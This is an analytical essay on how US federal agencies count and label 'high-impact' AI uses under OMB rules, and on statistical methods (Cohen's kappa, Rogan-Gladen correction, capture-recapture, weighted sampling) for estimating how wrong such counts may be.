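The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the reporting rules. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) exempts the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system. Every other agency must report. An agency that uses no AI must tell OMB and post a notice on its website, so readers can tell that it didn't simply fail to report.

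OMB defines a use case as the "specific scenario in which AI is designed, developed, procured, or used" to advance an agency's mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. If many offices use AI for the same common purpose, the agency can report it once. So a trial with ten users could take up one line in the inventory, the same as a tool that scores every applicant for a benefit.

The list also includes AI that isn't influencing anything yet. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which reconstructs the inventory from OMB's data file, counts 1,479 use cases in development, 440 pilots, 1,040 deployed and 314 retired since the previous year. The remaining 338 fall under none of these stages. Agencies described only 29% of the 3,611 use cases as deployed.

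OMB considers it impracticable to report every instance of common commercial software, so agencies instead certify on a form that they use AI for any of 20 ordinary purposes. These include sorting email, transcribing meetings, booking travel, generating code, writing first drafts of briefings and summarising long reports. Agencies must still report high-impact uses individually, which requires someone to recognise that a use is high-impact.

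This simplification is sensible for travel bookings, but it can hide a lot of AI use. OMB's deputy director for management, Eric Ueland, said that more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees each. An agency can cover most of what those employees do by ticking a few boxes on the form. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* adds a separate file that estimates the number of software licences in each category, but not what staff used them for.

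The agents in the training-run example summarised old experiments and drafted a memo, and both tasks are on OMB's list. An AI developer that copied the federal rules could certify both in bulk and never record that the memo settled a $20 million commitment.

OMB also excludes AI that carries out basic or applied research. Agencies must still report research that aims to develop a particular AI application for their own use, research AI that already controls or significantly influences decisions about individuals, and research AI with an approved agreement to move into operations. This exclusion may suit a department that funds astronomy, but an AI developer that used it could leave much of its most important work out of the count.

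Agencies can withhold entries from the public list if the law protects the information. They cannot do so to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment, and they must publish the rest of an entry if only some details are sensitive. AI Analytics found 24 withheld entries, 15 of them at NASA.

### The "principal basis" test

Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set the current test for high-impact AI. Russell Vought is OMB's director, and agencies usually call this memorandum M-25-21. AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

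- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets or resources, including valuable property and sensitive government information

The memorandum then lists 15 categories that agencies should presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, forecasting crime, assessing the risk posed by visa applicants, deciding on loans and benefits, and hiring or disciplining federal staff.

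An agency can decide that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact. An official writes down the reasons and notifies the agency's chief AI officer, who keeps a central record of these determinations, gives them to OMB on request and can reverse them at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of each determination with its justification. Vought explains the main ground in a footnote, which is that AI can be part of a process in a presumed category without its output being a principal basis for the decision.

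The presumption is weak because the 15 categories cover only AI "that serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action. An official who thinks a fraud score is just one input could conclude that the presumption never applied, and might then see no need to write anything down. The count of recorded determinations could therefore understate how often officials reasoned this way.

The label also combines AI's influence with the decision's impact, as the EU's exemption does, so a missing label doesn't show which of the two the agency considered low.

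Vought says a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but the memorandum gives no way to measure how much a person relied on the output. If a loan officer follows every score without opening the file, the score is clearly a principal basis for the decision. If the officer reads the score, the credit history and a letter from the applicant, reasonable people could disagree about whether the score is a principal basis.

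The memorandum refers to "a principal basis", which leaves room for several, so the loan officer's score could qualify alongside the credit history. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) instead describes the test as whether AI is "the principal basis", and reports agencies' reasons for removing labels in the same words. If officials also read it that way, they are applying a stricter test than Vought wrote, because AI would have to outweigh everything else.

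Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the wording could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She said that AI usually informs a person, and it can be very hard to tell whether it was a principal basis for the decision. She thought it much easier to ask whether AI was part of the decision-making process.

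Friedler is right that her question would be easier to answer, but it covers only whether AI was present. Labelling every serious decision that meets this low threshold could overwhelm reviewers, and in his memorandum, Vought explicitly aims to keep requirements to the minimum necessary. A broader count with a separate rating of reliance would avoid this problem, because the agency could save its most demanding checks for cases rated high.

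A later section of the memorandum does recognise that risks can arise when AI "merely informs" a decision, and even when the people involved don't know how far AI influenced it. The high-impact label wasn't meant to cover all of those risks, so the 445 shouldn't be read as a count of every serious decision process in which AI plays a part.

### How agencies applied the label

| Agency | High-impact use cases | All use cases | Share |
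|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |
| All agencies | 445 | 3,611 | 12% |

The counts come from AI Analytics, whose list by agency adds up to 443 rather than 445. The first four agencies account for 93% of the high-impact total.

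The 12% in the last row is the share of AI uses that are high-impact. The inventory doesn't show what share of high-impact work uses AI, because agencies don't list important decisions they make without AI.

Some of the difference between Veterans Affairs (VA) and Health and Human Services (HHS) is surely real, because the VA treats patients and many of its tools directly affect their care. But HHS includes the agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, and Brookings counts 89 HHS use cases as health and medical. If half of those 89 qualified as high-impact, the government-wide total would rise by about 10%. Officials at one department can therefore noticeably change the national figure by how they apply the label.

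Similar functions can also be classified differently. One of the VA's high-impact entries is a tool that summarises clinical data, while summarising a long report is on OMB's list for bulk certification. Both classifications may be correct, because a missing allergy in a patient's summary is more dangerous than a missing paragraph in a budget report. An official has to know how colleagues will use the summary before classifying the tool.

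FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* describes how agencies classify their AI tools. A Department of Energy working group wrote a checklist. The Department of Transportation has a mandatory system for recording determinations and a committee that reviews effects on safety, rights and security. Labor uses an impact assessment form. Because each agency designed its own procedure, two agencies could follow theirs carefully and still classify the same tool differently.

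Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticises agencies for applying the label inconsistently and for limiting most descriptions to a single sentence. The short descriptions make the inconsistency hard to prove, because a reader who sees "assists staff in reviewing applications" can't tell whether the tool corrects spelling or recommends refusals.

### The 110 cases that agencies ruled out

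The 2025 data file has a separate value for uses that an agency presumed to be high-impact but decided were not. AI Analytics found 110 of these in OMB's file, the same number that FedScoop reported from the consolidated inventory. They are not part of the 445. AI Analytics warns that searching the column for "high-impact" will include them by mistake, which would give 555, or 15% of all use cases.

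Wirtschafter told FedScoop that many agencies justified these decisions by saying that AI wasn't the principal basis for the outcome. That could be true in all 110 cases. For example, a hospital might use AI to flag scans for a second look after a radiologist has already read every one. But agencies could also find it convenient to say this about a tool whose output staff nearly always follow. An override rate or a trial with planted errors would help distinguish these cases, but OMB doesn't ask for either on its form.

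Agencies have a practical reason to prefer the narrower reading. If a deployed use is high-impact, the agency must test it beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI. Pilots can be exempt if they are limited in scale and duration.

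An agency can waive one of these duties if it finds the duty unworkable, but only the chief AI officer can sign the waiver, and only after a risk assessment specific to the system. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. If the agency instead determines that the use isn't high-impact, none of the duties apply, and OMB sees the paperwork only if it asks. None of the roughly 20 agencies whose compliance plans FedScoop examined in autumn 2025 said it had approved a waiver. Agencies may not have needed any, but the rules also make it easier to remove the high-impact label than to get a waiver.

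FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, with some adding detail and some removing high-impact labels. Agencies may have removed labels to escape the duties, or the deadline may have prompted officials to review provisional labels properly for the first time. NASA says it initially identified three potentially high-impact uses and that "after thorough assessment they did not meet the criteria"; it now lists one.

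### What happened when the definition changed

The federal inventory shows how the count changed when the definition did. Under the Biden administration, agencies labelled uses "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome. The Trump administration merged the two labels into "high-impact" and introduced the principal-basis test. The number of labelled uses rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%.

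Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years by agency and name. Of these, 207 had a label in 2024. By the following year, 175 of them had kept one and 32 had lost it, while eight other matched uses had gained one, so the number of labelled uses fell by 12% to 183. The overall total rose only because agencies reported other high-impact uses that Brookings couldn't match to an earlier entry.

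Nine of the 32 downgraded uses were law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. The 32 included software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to examine first. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason for the downgrade was that AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. An analyst might well make the final decision on each threat, but a threat that the software ranks at the bottom may wait a long time for review. The plans that agents left out of the training-run memo raised the same problem.

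The 12% fall is a rough estimate of the new definition's effect, because 144 of the 351 uses that agencies labelled in 2024 had no match. Some agencies don't give their use cases permanent identifiers, and OMB's consolidated lists for 2023 and 2024 left out the identifiers that did exist. A renamed system therefore looks like one retired system and one new one. If agencies were more likely to rename the systems they reclassified, the true effect would be larger.

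### Why growth was both 70% and 105%

Government Executive reported that the number of use cases grew by 105% in 2025, while FedScoop reported growth of nearly 70%. Both used the same 2025 total of 3,611 but compared it with different versions of the 2024 total.

| Inventory | Agencies | Use cases | Labelled high-impact, or rights- or safety-impacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 710 | No comparable label |
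| 2024, as of mid-December | 37 | 1,757 | 227 |
| 2024, after later updates | 41 | 2,133 | 351 |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 |

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* listed 1,757 use cases on 17 December 2024, one day after submissions were due. It covered 37 agencies but not yet Justice, Transportation or Education. According to FedScoop's *Generative AI use is ‘escalating rapidly’ in federal agencies, GAO finds*, an update in early 2025 added about 370 use cases. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives the later total as 2,133 across 41 agencies.

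3,611 ÷ 1,757 = 2.06, or growth of about 105%

3,611 ÷ 2,133 = 1.69, or growth of about 69%

The second figure is better because the first treats agencies that filed their 2024 inventories late as if they had started using AI in 2025. The choice of baseline matters even more for high-impact uses, which rose by 96% from the December baseline but by only 27% from the updated one.

Before OMB published its consolidated file, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted 2,987 active uses at the 29 agencies that had posted their data by early February, up 77% from 1,684 a year earlier. The number of agencies in the final 2025 inventory is also unclear. Brookings and AI Analytics count 41, while Government Executive counts 56. The larger figure might include agencies that only certified common commercial products or reported no AI.

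The 69% increase isn't a reliable measure of growth in AI use either. NASA went from 18 use cases to 425, accounting for 407 of the 1,478 that agencies added. NASA's spokeswoman, Jennifer Dooren, told FedScoop that the agency's strategy and use of AI had changed little, but that it had started to include research and development uses after changes in the reporting requirements and feedback on its 2024 submission. Without NASA in either year, the inventory grew by 51%.

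The Department of Energy's entries rose by 330%, to 340. FedScoop doesn't give a reason for that rise, but notes that the department attributed an earlier jump, in 2023, to a clarification of what counted as research. If the latest jump had the same cause, changes in how these two agencies report research would explain about 45% of the government's total increase.

NASA's research entries also lowered the high-impact share. Dooren said most of NASA's AI systems remain in research because the safety standards for human spaceflight are so strict. Without NASA, the 2025 share is 13.9% instead of 12.3%, so part of the fall from 16.5% came from adding hundreds of low-impact research uses to the total, rather than from a change in how agencies labelled important uses.

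### What auditors found

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the early inventories. Twenty of 23 agencies reported a total of about 1,200 current and planned uses for the 2022 fiscal year, but only about 200 were in operation. The other three agencies reported none. NASA had one of the two highest counts, which later fell to 18 before returning to among the highest.

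Five of the 20 inventories had comprehensive information for every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as entries that omitted the stage of development. Two inventories listed systems that the agencies later decided were not AI, so an inaccurate inventory can overcount as well as undercount.

GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and 15 of these asked an agency to complete and correct its inventory. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies had implemented four of the 35 by July 2025, none of which concerned an inventory. One concerned OMB's policy roadmap, two concerned staff rotation programmes, and the fourth concerned a plan at the Department of Transportation.

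That record makes progress look slower than it was, because GAO's notes on the inventory recommendations date mostly from 2024 and agencies have published newer inventories since. OMB has issued detailed instructions with standard fields, and it now publishes the agencies' entries in one file. Participation has nearly doubled since 2023. But the inventories are still missing information, and the gaps now affect the uses that matter most.

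AI Analytics found that agencies had left each safeguard field blank for about 71% of the 445 high-impact uses. Only 16 entries reported an established appeal process. Some of these blanks may be permitted, because OMB requires the safeguard fields only for fully deployed uses, and some of the 445 are pilots or still in development. Brookings looked only at deployed uses and still found that more than 85% lacked some required information.

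A blank field doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing. Agencies first published these inventories in January, more than two months before the safeguards were due, and some may not have updated every field afterwards. Friedler told FedScoop that the VA had described its risk management in more detail in 2024. She accepted that the VA might be taking the same care but choosing to publish less, though she said the omission left her much less confident.

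### Why an agency might report few uses or none

A short inventory doesn't necessarily mean that an agency uses little AI, as the Small Business Administration (SBA) shows. It published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's account of a 2026 GAO review. Its first, published in March 2026, listed seven uses, which officials said "are not close to full implementation". Yet the SBA had publicly acknowledged using AI to detect fraud in loan programmes and to screen applications for pandemic relief. According to ExecutiveGov, Senator Joni Ernst asked in 2024 why it hadn't reported some of these uses. The agency has accepted GAO's recommendations to write down its reporting procedures and assign responsibility for them.

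The SBA's missing inventories don't show that it used no AI or that it was hiding anything, since an agency without a reporting procedure could fail to file because nobody was assigned to do it. Low numbers elsewhere have at least four possible explanations, and each requires different evidence.

Sometimes an agency has nothing to report. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the Export-Import Bank and the Federal Housing Finance Agency all said in 2025 that they had no high-impact AI. This is plausible for small agencies with few AI systems, but a reader can't confirm it from their statements. An auditor could compare the claim with purchase records and with the software that staff actually use to make decisions.

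The 110 uses excluded under a narrow definition remain on the list, and agencies must publish their reasons, so an outsider can dispute each exclusion. A use that an official never presumed to be high-impact is harder to find. The most useful place to look would be among unlabelled entries in the 15 categories presumed to be high-impact, such as the health and medical uses at HHS.

Ignorance can matter as much as deliberate omission. Brookings reports that some offices are unsure what to include and in how much detail. The Department of the Interior said that the various meanings of "AI" had caused "skepticism and confusion" among its staff. An office may not realise that software it bought years ago now contains an AI feature, so an official can fill in the form honestly but incorrectly. Clearer examples and a search of purchase records would help more than penalties.

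Incentives are the hardest explanation to establish, because they can influence how officials read an ambiguous rule without anyone lying. Agencies have a reason to report many use cases, because the White House wants them to adopt AI quickly, and a reason to label few of them high-impact, because that label carries duties. The 2025 inventory's higher total and lower high-impact share are consistent with these incentives, but NASA's research entries and the new definition would have moved the figures in the same directions.

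An AI developer that keeps its own list could make these explanations easier to tell apart by recording the date, author and reason for every change of label. Suppose 60 training runs, releases and other commitments are marked high-impact at the start of a quarter, and 48 at the end. If the record shows that teams cancelled four, reviewers found the AI's part in three to be trivial, and five lost the label in the week before a mandatory audit, the auditor knows to start with those five.

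## How large the counting errors can be

A developer that records every label change can still get the labels wrong. Two people may classify the same decision differently, software that screens a million decisions will flag some harmless ones, and some decisions never reach the list. Researchers in medicine and other fields have methods for estimating these errors, but they work least well when a developer searches a very large log for a few high-impact decisions.

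### Agreement between raters

As an illustration, suppose two people independently rate the same 100 decisions.

| | Rater B: high-impact | Rater B: not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: high-impact | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Rater A: not | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds reliable. But they would agree on most of them even if neither had read a word, because both reject nearly everything. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, adjusts for this:

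Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

To find the chance agreement, imagine that each rater marks 10% of decisions as high-impact at random. Both would mark the same decision 10% × 10% = 1% of the time, and both would reject it 90% × 90% = 81% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 82%, and:

Kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa is only 0.44 here, despite 90% agreement, because the category is rare. If the raters had accepted the same 45 decisions, rejected the same 45 and disagreed on 10, chance agreement would be only 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

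In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026), two veterinary eye specialists examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 88% of the dogs, but kappa was 0.18 because they passed nearly every dog. When the researchers altered the data to make passes and failures about equally common, but kept the number of disagreements the same, kappa rose to 0.77.

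Statisticians disagree about whether kappa is too harsh. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, treat a low kappa despite high agreement as a paradox and recommend the B-statistic instead, which gives 0.88 for a table with the same proportions as the one above. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* adds that kappa's model of chance is unrealistic, since raters don't simply guess. The objection is fair, because the two people in the example may have rejected 85 routine decisions for good reasons.

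For a count of high-impact decisions, however, 0.88 is too flattering. At least one rater marked 15 decisions as high-impact, and they agreed on only five of them. It is more informative to report agreement separately for each label:

Agreement on "high-impact" = (2 × 5) ÷ (2 × 5 + 5 + 5) = 50%

Agreement on "not high-impact" = (2 × 85) ÷ (2 × 85 + 5 + 5) = 94%

Both raters also report the same total, 10, so a director who compared only the totals would see no disagreement. An AI rater's total can likewise hide errors in its individual labels. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), the language model Zephyr classified 43.0% of a set of tweets as hateful, which matched the true rate. But it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones, and the two errors cancelled out in the total. An auditor who used Zephyr's labels to choose tweets for review would have picked many of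 the wrong ones.

### When high-impact decisions are rare

Mistakes cancelled out in the tweets partly because hateful tweets were common. They are much less likely to cancel out when a developer uses software to search its agents' logs. Suppose 1,000 of the million decisions in a log are high-impact. A classifier has a sensitivity of 90% (it catches 90% of the high-impact decisions) and a specificity of 99% (it correctly rejects 99% of the others).

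| | Flagged | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Not high-impact | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The classifier labels 10,890 decisions as high-impact, nearly 11 times the true number. Only 900 of them (8%) really are high-impact, a percentage epidemiologists call the positive predictive value. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines it as true positives divided by all positives, true and false, which gives the same result.

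The reported total also changes little when the number of high-impact decisions changes or when the classifier misses more of them. If the number of high-impact decisions doubled to 2,000, the reported total would rise by only 8%, to 11,780. If the classifier's sensitivity fell from 90% to 50%, the total would be 10,490, even though the classifier would miss half of the high-impact decisions.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses language models to label daily samples of content and estimate how often users see posts that break the rules. If one view in 1,000 involves such a post, wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other views makes about half of all detections false. Pinterest therefore writes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as long as the models still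 catch enough real cases.

Other studies have found the opposite error. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), language models labelled Bengali social media posts and on average missed 80% of those that people considered hateful and 75% of the sarcastic ones. They often defaulted to labels such as "No" or "Neutral". The sample included only 46 hateful posts, so the 80% figure is imprecise.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) compared how models and people marked errors in translations. The models agreed with people far less on rare kinds of error than on common ones, and on some, such as currency formats, no model matched the human labels even once. Human annotators also agreed poorly with one another on the rare kinds, so part of the difficulty comes from the categories.

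None of these studies involved business decisions, and newer models may do better. But the studies give a developer little reason to assume 90% sensitivity or 99% specificity without testing, even for a well-known model. In one policy area at Pinterest, one model's sensitivity to violations was 14 percentage points lower than a single human reviewer's, while another's was 4 points higher. A majority vote of three models had a sensitivity 5 points lower than the reviewer's but raised fewer false alarms.

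### Correcting the total

If a developer knows how often its classifier makes each kind of mistake, it can estimate the true number without finding every mistake. The method is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in two steps. First, the reported rate is the sum of true and false positives:

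Reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

True rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the classifier flagged 10,890 of a million decisions, or 1.089%:

True rate = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89 = 0.001

The corrected rate of one in 1,000 gives the right count, 1,000 out of a million decisions. The correction doesn't identify those decisions, so the developer still has to find the 900 that are among the 10,890 flagged decisions and the 100 that the classifier missed.

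The correction is exact here because the example uses the true specificity. The next table shows the result when the developer assumes 99% but the true figure is slightly different.

| True specificity | Decisions reported | Corrected total, assuming 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 98.9% | 11,889 | About 2,120 |
| 99.0% | 10,890 | 1,000 |
| 99.1% | 9,891 | About −120 |

An error of a tenth of a percentage point can double the corrected total or make it negative. A negative total is clearly wrong, but a total of 2,120 looks plausible.

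To measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points with 95% confidence, people would have to check about 38,000 decisions that turn out not to be high-impact. Even then, the corrected total could be anywhere from zero to about 2,120.

An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how uncertain a corrected rate can be when the test's accuracy is estimated from a small sample. Of 225 pregnant people in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for test errors reduced this to 2.4%. But the test's specificity was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, and the corrected rate had a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The true rate could plausibly be anything from zero to almost 10%.

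A developer should publish that uncertainty with the corrected figure. The original Rogan-Gladen confidence interval performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a later version that adjusts for small samples. They also suggest checking a few cases of each kind first, then choosing the remaining cases to narrow the interval as much as possible. When the decisions being counted are rare, the remaining checks would mostly be of harmless decisions.

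Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the mix of cases changes, provided that the AI rater's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They may not for a developer whose agents change every few months. Suppose the developer measures a specificity of 99% in spring and reuses the figure in autumn, when the agents' memos are longer and the true specificity has fallen to 98.9%. If the number of high-impact decisions has halved from 1,000 to 500, the corrected total will still rise to about 1,620.

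Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. AI models graded two other models' answers to exam questions, and Fiedler corrected both sets of grades using error rates from only one of the graded models. In one of the two subjects, the corrected grades put the wrong model ahead with high confidence. A developer should therefore measure the error rates again each quarter, using decisions from that quarter.

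### Decisions that nobody listed

So far, this section has considered only decisions that appear somewhere in the records. To estimate how many are on no list, a developer can use capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and later check how many animals in a second catch have tags. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology with Applications to Pertussis and Pneumococcal Invasive Disease* explains that disease researchers do the same by merging lists of patients.

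Suppose a staff survey finds 60 high-impact decisions, a search of the logs finds 80, and 30 are on both lists. The log search found 30 of the survey's 60, or half. If it also found half of all high-impact decisions, its 80 must be half of the total:

Estimated total = 60 × 80 ÷ 30 = 160

The two lists contain 60 + 80 − 30 = 110 different decisions, so about 50 are on neither.

*Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap* lists four strong assumptions behind capture-recapture estimates. The population must not change between the two searches, the researcher must match the records correctly, being on one list must not affect the chance of being on the other, and every member must have the same chance of appearing on a list. A developer can satisfy the first assumption by having both searches cover the same quarter.

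Matching is harder, because the survey may refer to "the June launch" while the log contains a job number. If the developer misses five of the 30 matches, the estimate rises from 160 to 192. The developer should also remove decisions that aren't high-impact before comparing the lists. If 20 of the 80 log entries were false alarms and none of them were in the survey, removing them would lower the estimate from 160 to 120.

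The last assumption is the least realistic. Both methods will easily find a $20 million training run, and both may miss a small change to a data filter. For example, an organisation might actually have 200 high-impact decisions, 80 easy to find and 120 hard.

| | True number | Found by survey | Found in logs | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to find | 80 | 40 | 50 | 25 |
| Hard to find | 120 | 20 | 30 | 5 |
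| Total | 200 | 60 | 80 | 30 |

The totals are the same as before, so the method again gives 160, although the true number is 200. The easy decisions produce most of the matches, which makes both searches seem more thorough than they are. If the developer can tell the two groups apart, it can estimate each separately and get the right total: 40 × 50 ÷ 25 = 80, and 20 × 30 ÷ 5 = 120. But no calculation will reveal decisions that neither search could ever find, such as one that two managers made over lunch.

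Disease researchers face the same problem. According to *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, severe cases are more likely to be reported, which can make the estimated total too low and the reporting system look more complete than it is.

The estimate can also be too high. If staff fill in the survey only at a formal sign-off, while the log search mostly finds actions that needed no sign-off, few decisions will appear on both lists. With an overlap of 10 instead of 30, the estimate would be 480, so a developer can't assume its estimate is a minimum.

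A third list helps reveal such problems. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* used three lists of breast cancer cases. Comparing two lists at a time gave estimates of 766, 814 or 958 cases, depending on the pair. With the third list, the researchers could identify the two lists that were not independent, and combining those two gave an estimate of about 803. An AI developer could use its records of large computing jobs as a third list, though these would cover training runs much better than changes to a data filter.

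### A practical design

The developer should start with a codebook, a written set of definitions with examples and rules for difficult cases. In *What is a protest anyway?*, Halterman and Keith (2025) propose a demanding test for a codebook. Two experts who use only the codebook, without conferring, should agree almost perfectly. If raters agree on the high-impact label only 50% of the time, as in the first example, they need a better codebook before they start counting.

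Two people should then rate each sampled decision independently, with a third settling disagreements. If an AI model is one of the raters, the human rater shouldn't see its label before choosing their own. Running the same model twice doesn't provide a second independent rater, because both runs are likely to make the same mistakes.

The developer should also choose the model and its instructions before seeing any results. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) analysed over 13 million labels that 18 models produced for 37 social science tasks. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of model and instructions made an effect appear. A company that tried several combinations could find one that gave the count it wanted.

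The developer must also choose which decisions to check. Suppose it has time for people to check 3,400 of the million decisions in the earlier example, which would take about 570 hours if two raters each spent five minutes on every decision. A simple random sample of 3,400 would contain only three or four high-impact decisions, far too few for a useful estimate. The developer would do better to check 1,000 of the 10,890 flagged decisions, which should include about 83 high-impact ones, and use the other 2,400 checks to look for high-impact decisions among those the classifier rejected.

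Lawyers do something similar when software searches documents for a lawsuit. They call the share of the unreviewed pile that is relevant "elusion". According to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), a sample of 2,399 documents estimates elusion to within 2 percentage points, and lawyers came to favour that sample size. That margin is far too wide for rare decisions, since 2% of the 989,110 rejected decisions is almost 20,000.

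A classifier may have missed many high-impact decisions even if reviewers find none in a sample of the cases it didn't flag. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* describes the "rule of three": if reviewers check n cases and find none, the true rate could be as high as about 3 ÷ n. For 2,400 checks, that is 0.125%, or about 1,240 missed decisions. The classifier caught 900, so it may have found anywhere from 42% to all of the high-impact decisions. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) makes the same point about legal searches, where samples of this size can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee that the search succeeded.

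The developer can do better by concentrating its sample on rejected decisions that could have mattered. Suppose its permission list rules out all but 50,000 of them, because the rest only read files or took other actions that couldn't commit the organisation. If the 100 missed decisions are among those 50,000, a sample of 2,400 should find about five. An auditor should examine the rule that excluded the rest, because one wrongly excluded type of action could hide hundreds of missed decisions.

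Each decision found in a sample then has to count for all the similar ones that nobody checked:

Flagged: 83 ÷ 1,000 × 10,890 = about 904

Rejected: 5 ÷ 2,400 × 50,000 = about 104

Estimated total = about 1,000

Without these weights, the result would depend mainly on how many checks the developer assigned to each group. Pinterest refines this design by giving each post a risk score and sampling high-scoring posts more often, then using weights to correct for the uneven sampling. In three policy areas, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations in a sample of the same size. But in Dobi and colleagues' simulations, favouring high scores very heavily made the range of uncertainty 2.9 times as wide as favouring them moderately did, because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

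The developer should publish a range, along with how closely the raters agreed and which types of action were excluded. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 800 to 1,200 here. If the next quarter's range is 900 to 1,300, readers should not conclude from those figures that the number has risen.

### What statistics cannot repair

These corrections all treat the human raters' final label as the truth. If the codebook is incomplete, raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. Halterman and Keith compare four real codebooks for identifying protests in the news. One requires at least three participants, while another sets no minimum. One excludes violence by protesters, while others include it. A rater who applied each codebook perfectly would therefore get different counts from the same articles.

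The researchers then simulated a study of how peaceful protests affect votes, using a codebook that failed to mention violence. They used 1,000 expert labels to correct 10,000 AI labels, but the estimate remained biased because the experts had used the same incomplete codebook, so their labels couldn't reveal the problem. A more accurate AI model narrowed the range around the same wrong answer.

A codebook for high-impact decisions could fail in the same way if it included the term "serious losses" without specifying whose. Staff might all assume the losses were the company's and agree on every label. Asking people from outside the company to read the codebook is more likely to expose this than checking another thousand decisions.

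People can understand each other's definitions of "high-impact" and still disagree about which to use. Suppose the developer judges impact only by its own losses and counts 60 high-impact decisions, while a regulator also includes harm to the public and counts 90. Collecting a larger sample wouldn't settle which definition is better, and the average of 75 wouldn't be correct under either.

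## What a count says about an organisation's exposure

An organisation's exposure to AI failures depends on how many high-impact decisions AI influences, how often each kind of decision goes wrong, how much damage a mistake does and whether mistakes happen together. A count measures only the first of these, even if it has no errors and uses an agreed definition.

### An invented portfolio

Suppose a company uses AI to approve refunds, lend to customers, and plan the training and release of its own models. All the figures below are invented.

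| Decision | Number a year | Share wrong | Loss per mistake | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 200,000 | 2% | $20 | $80,000 |
| Credit | 2,000 | 3% | $5,000 | $300,000 |
| Training runs and releases | 4 | 5% | $50 million | $10 million |
| Total | 202,004 | | | $10.38 million |

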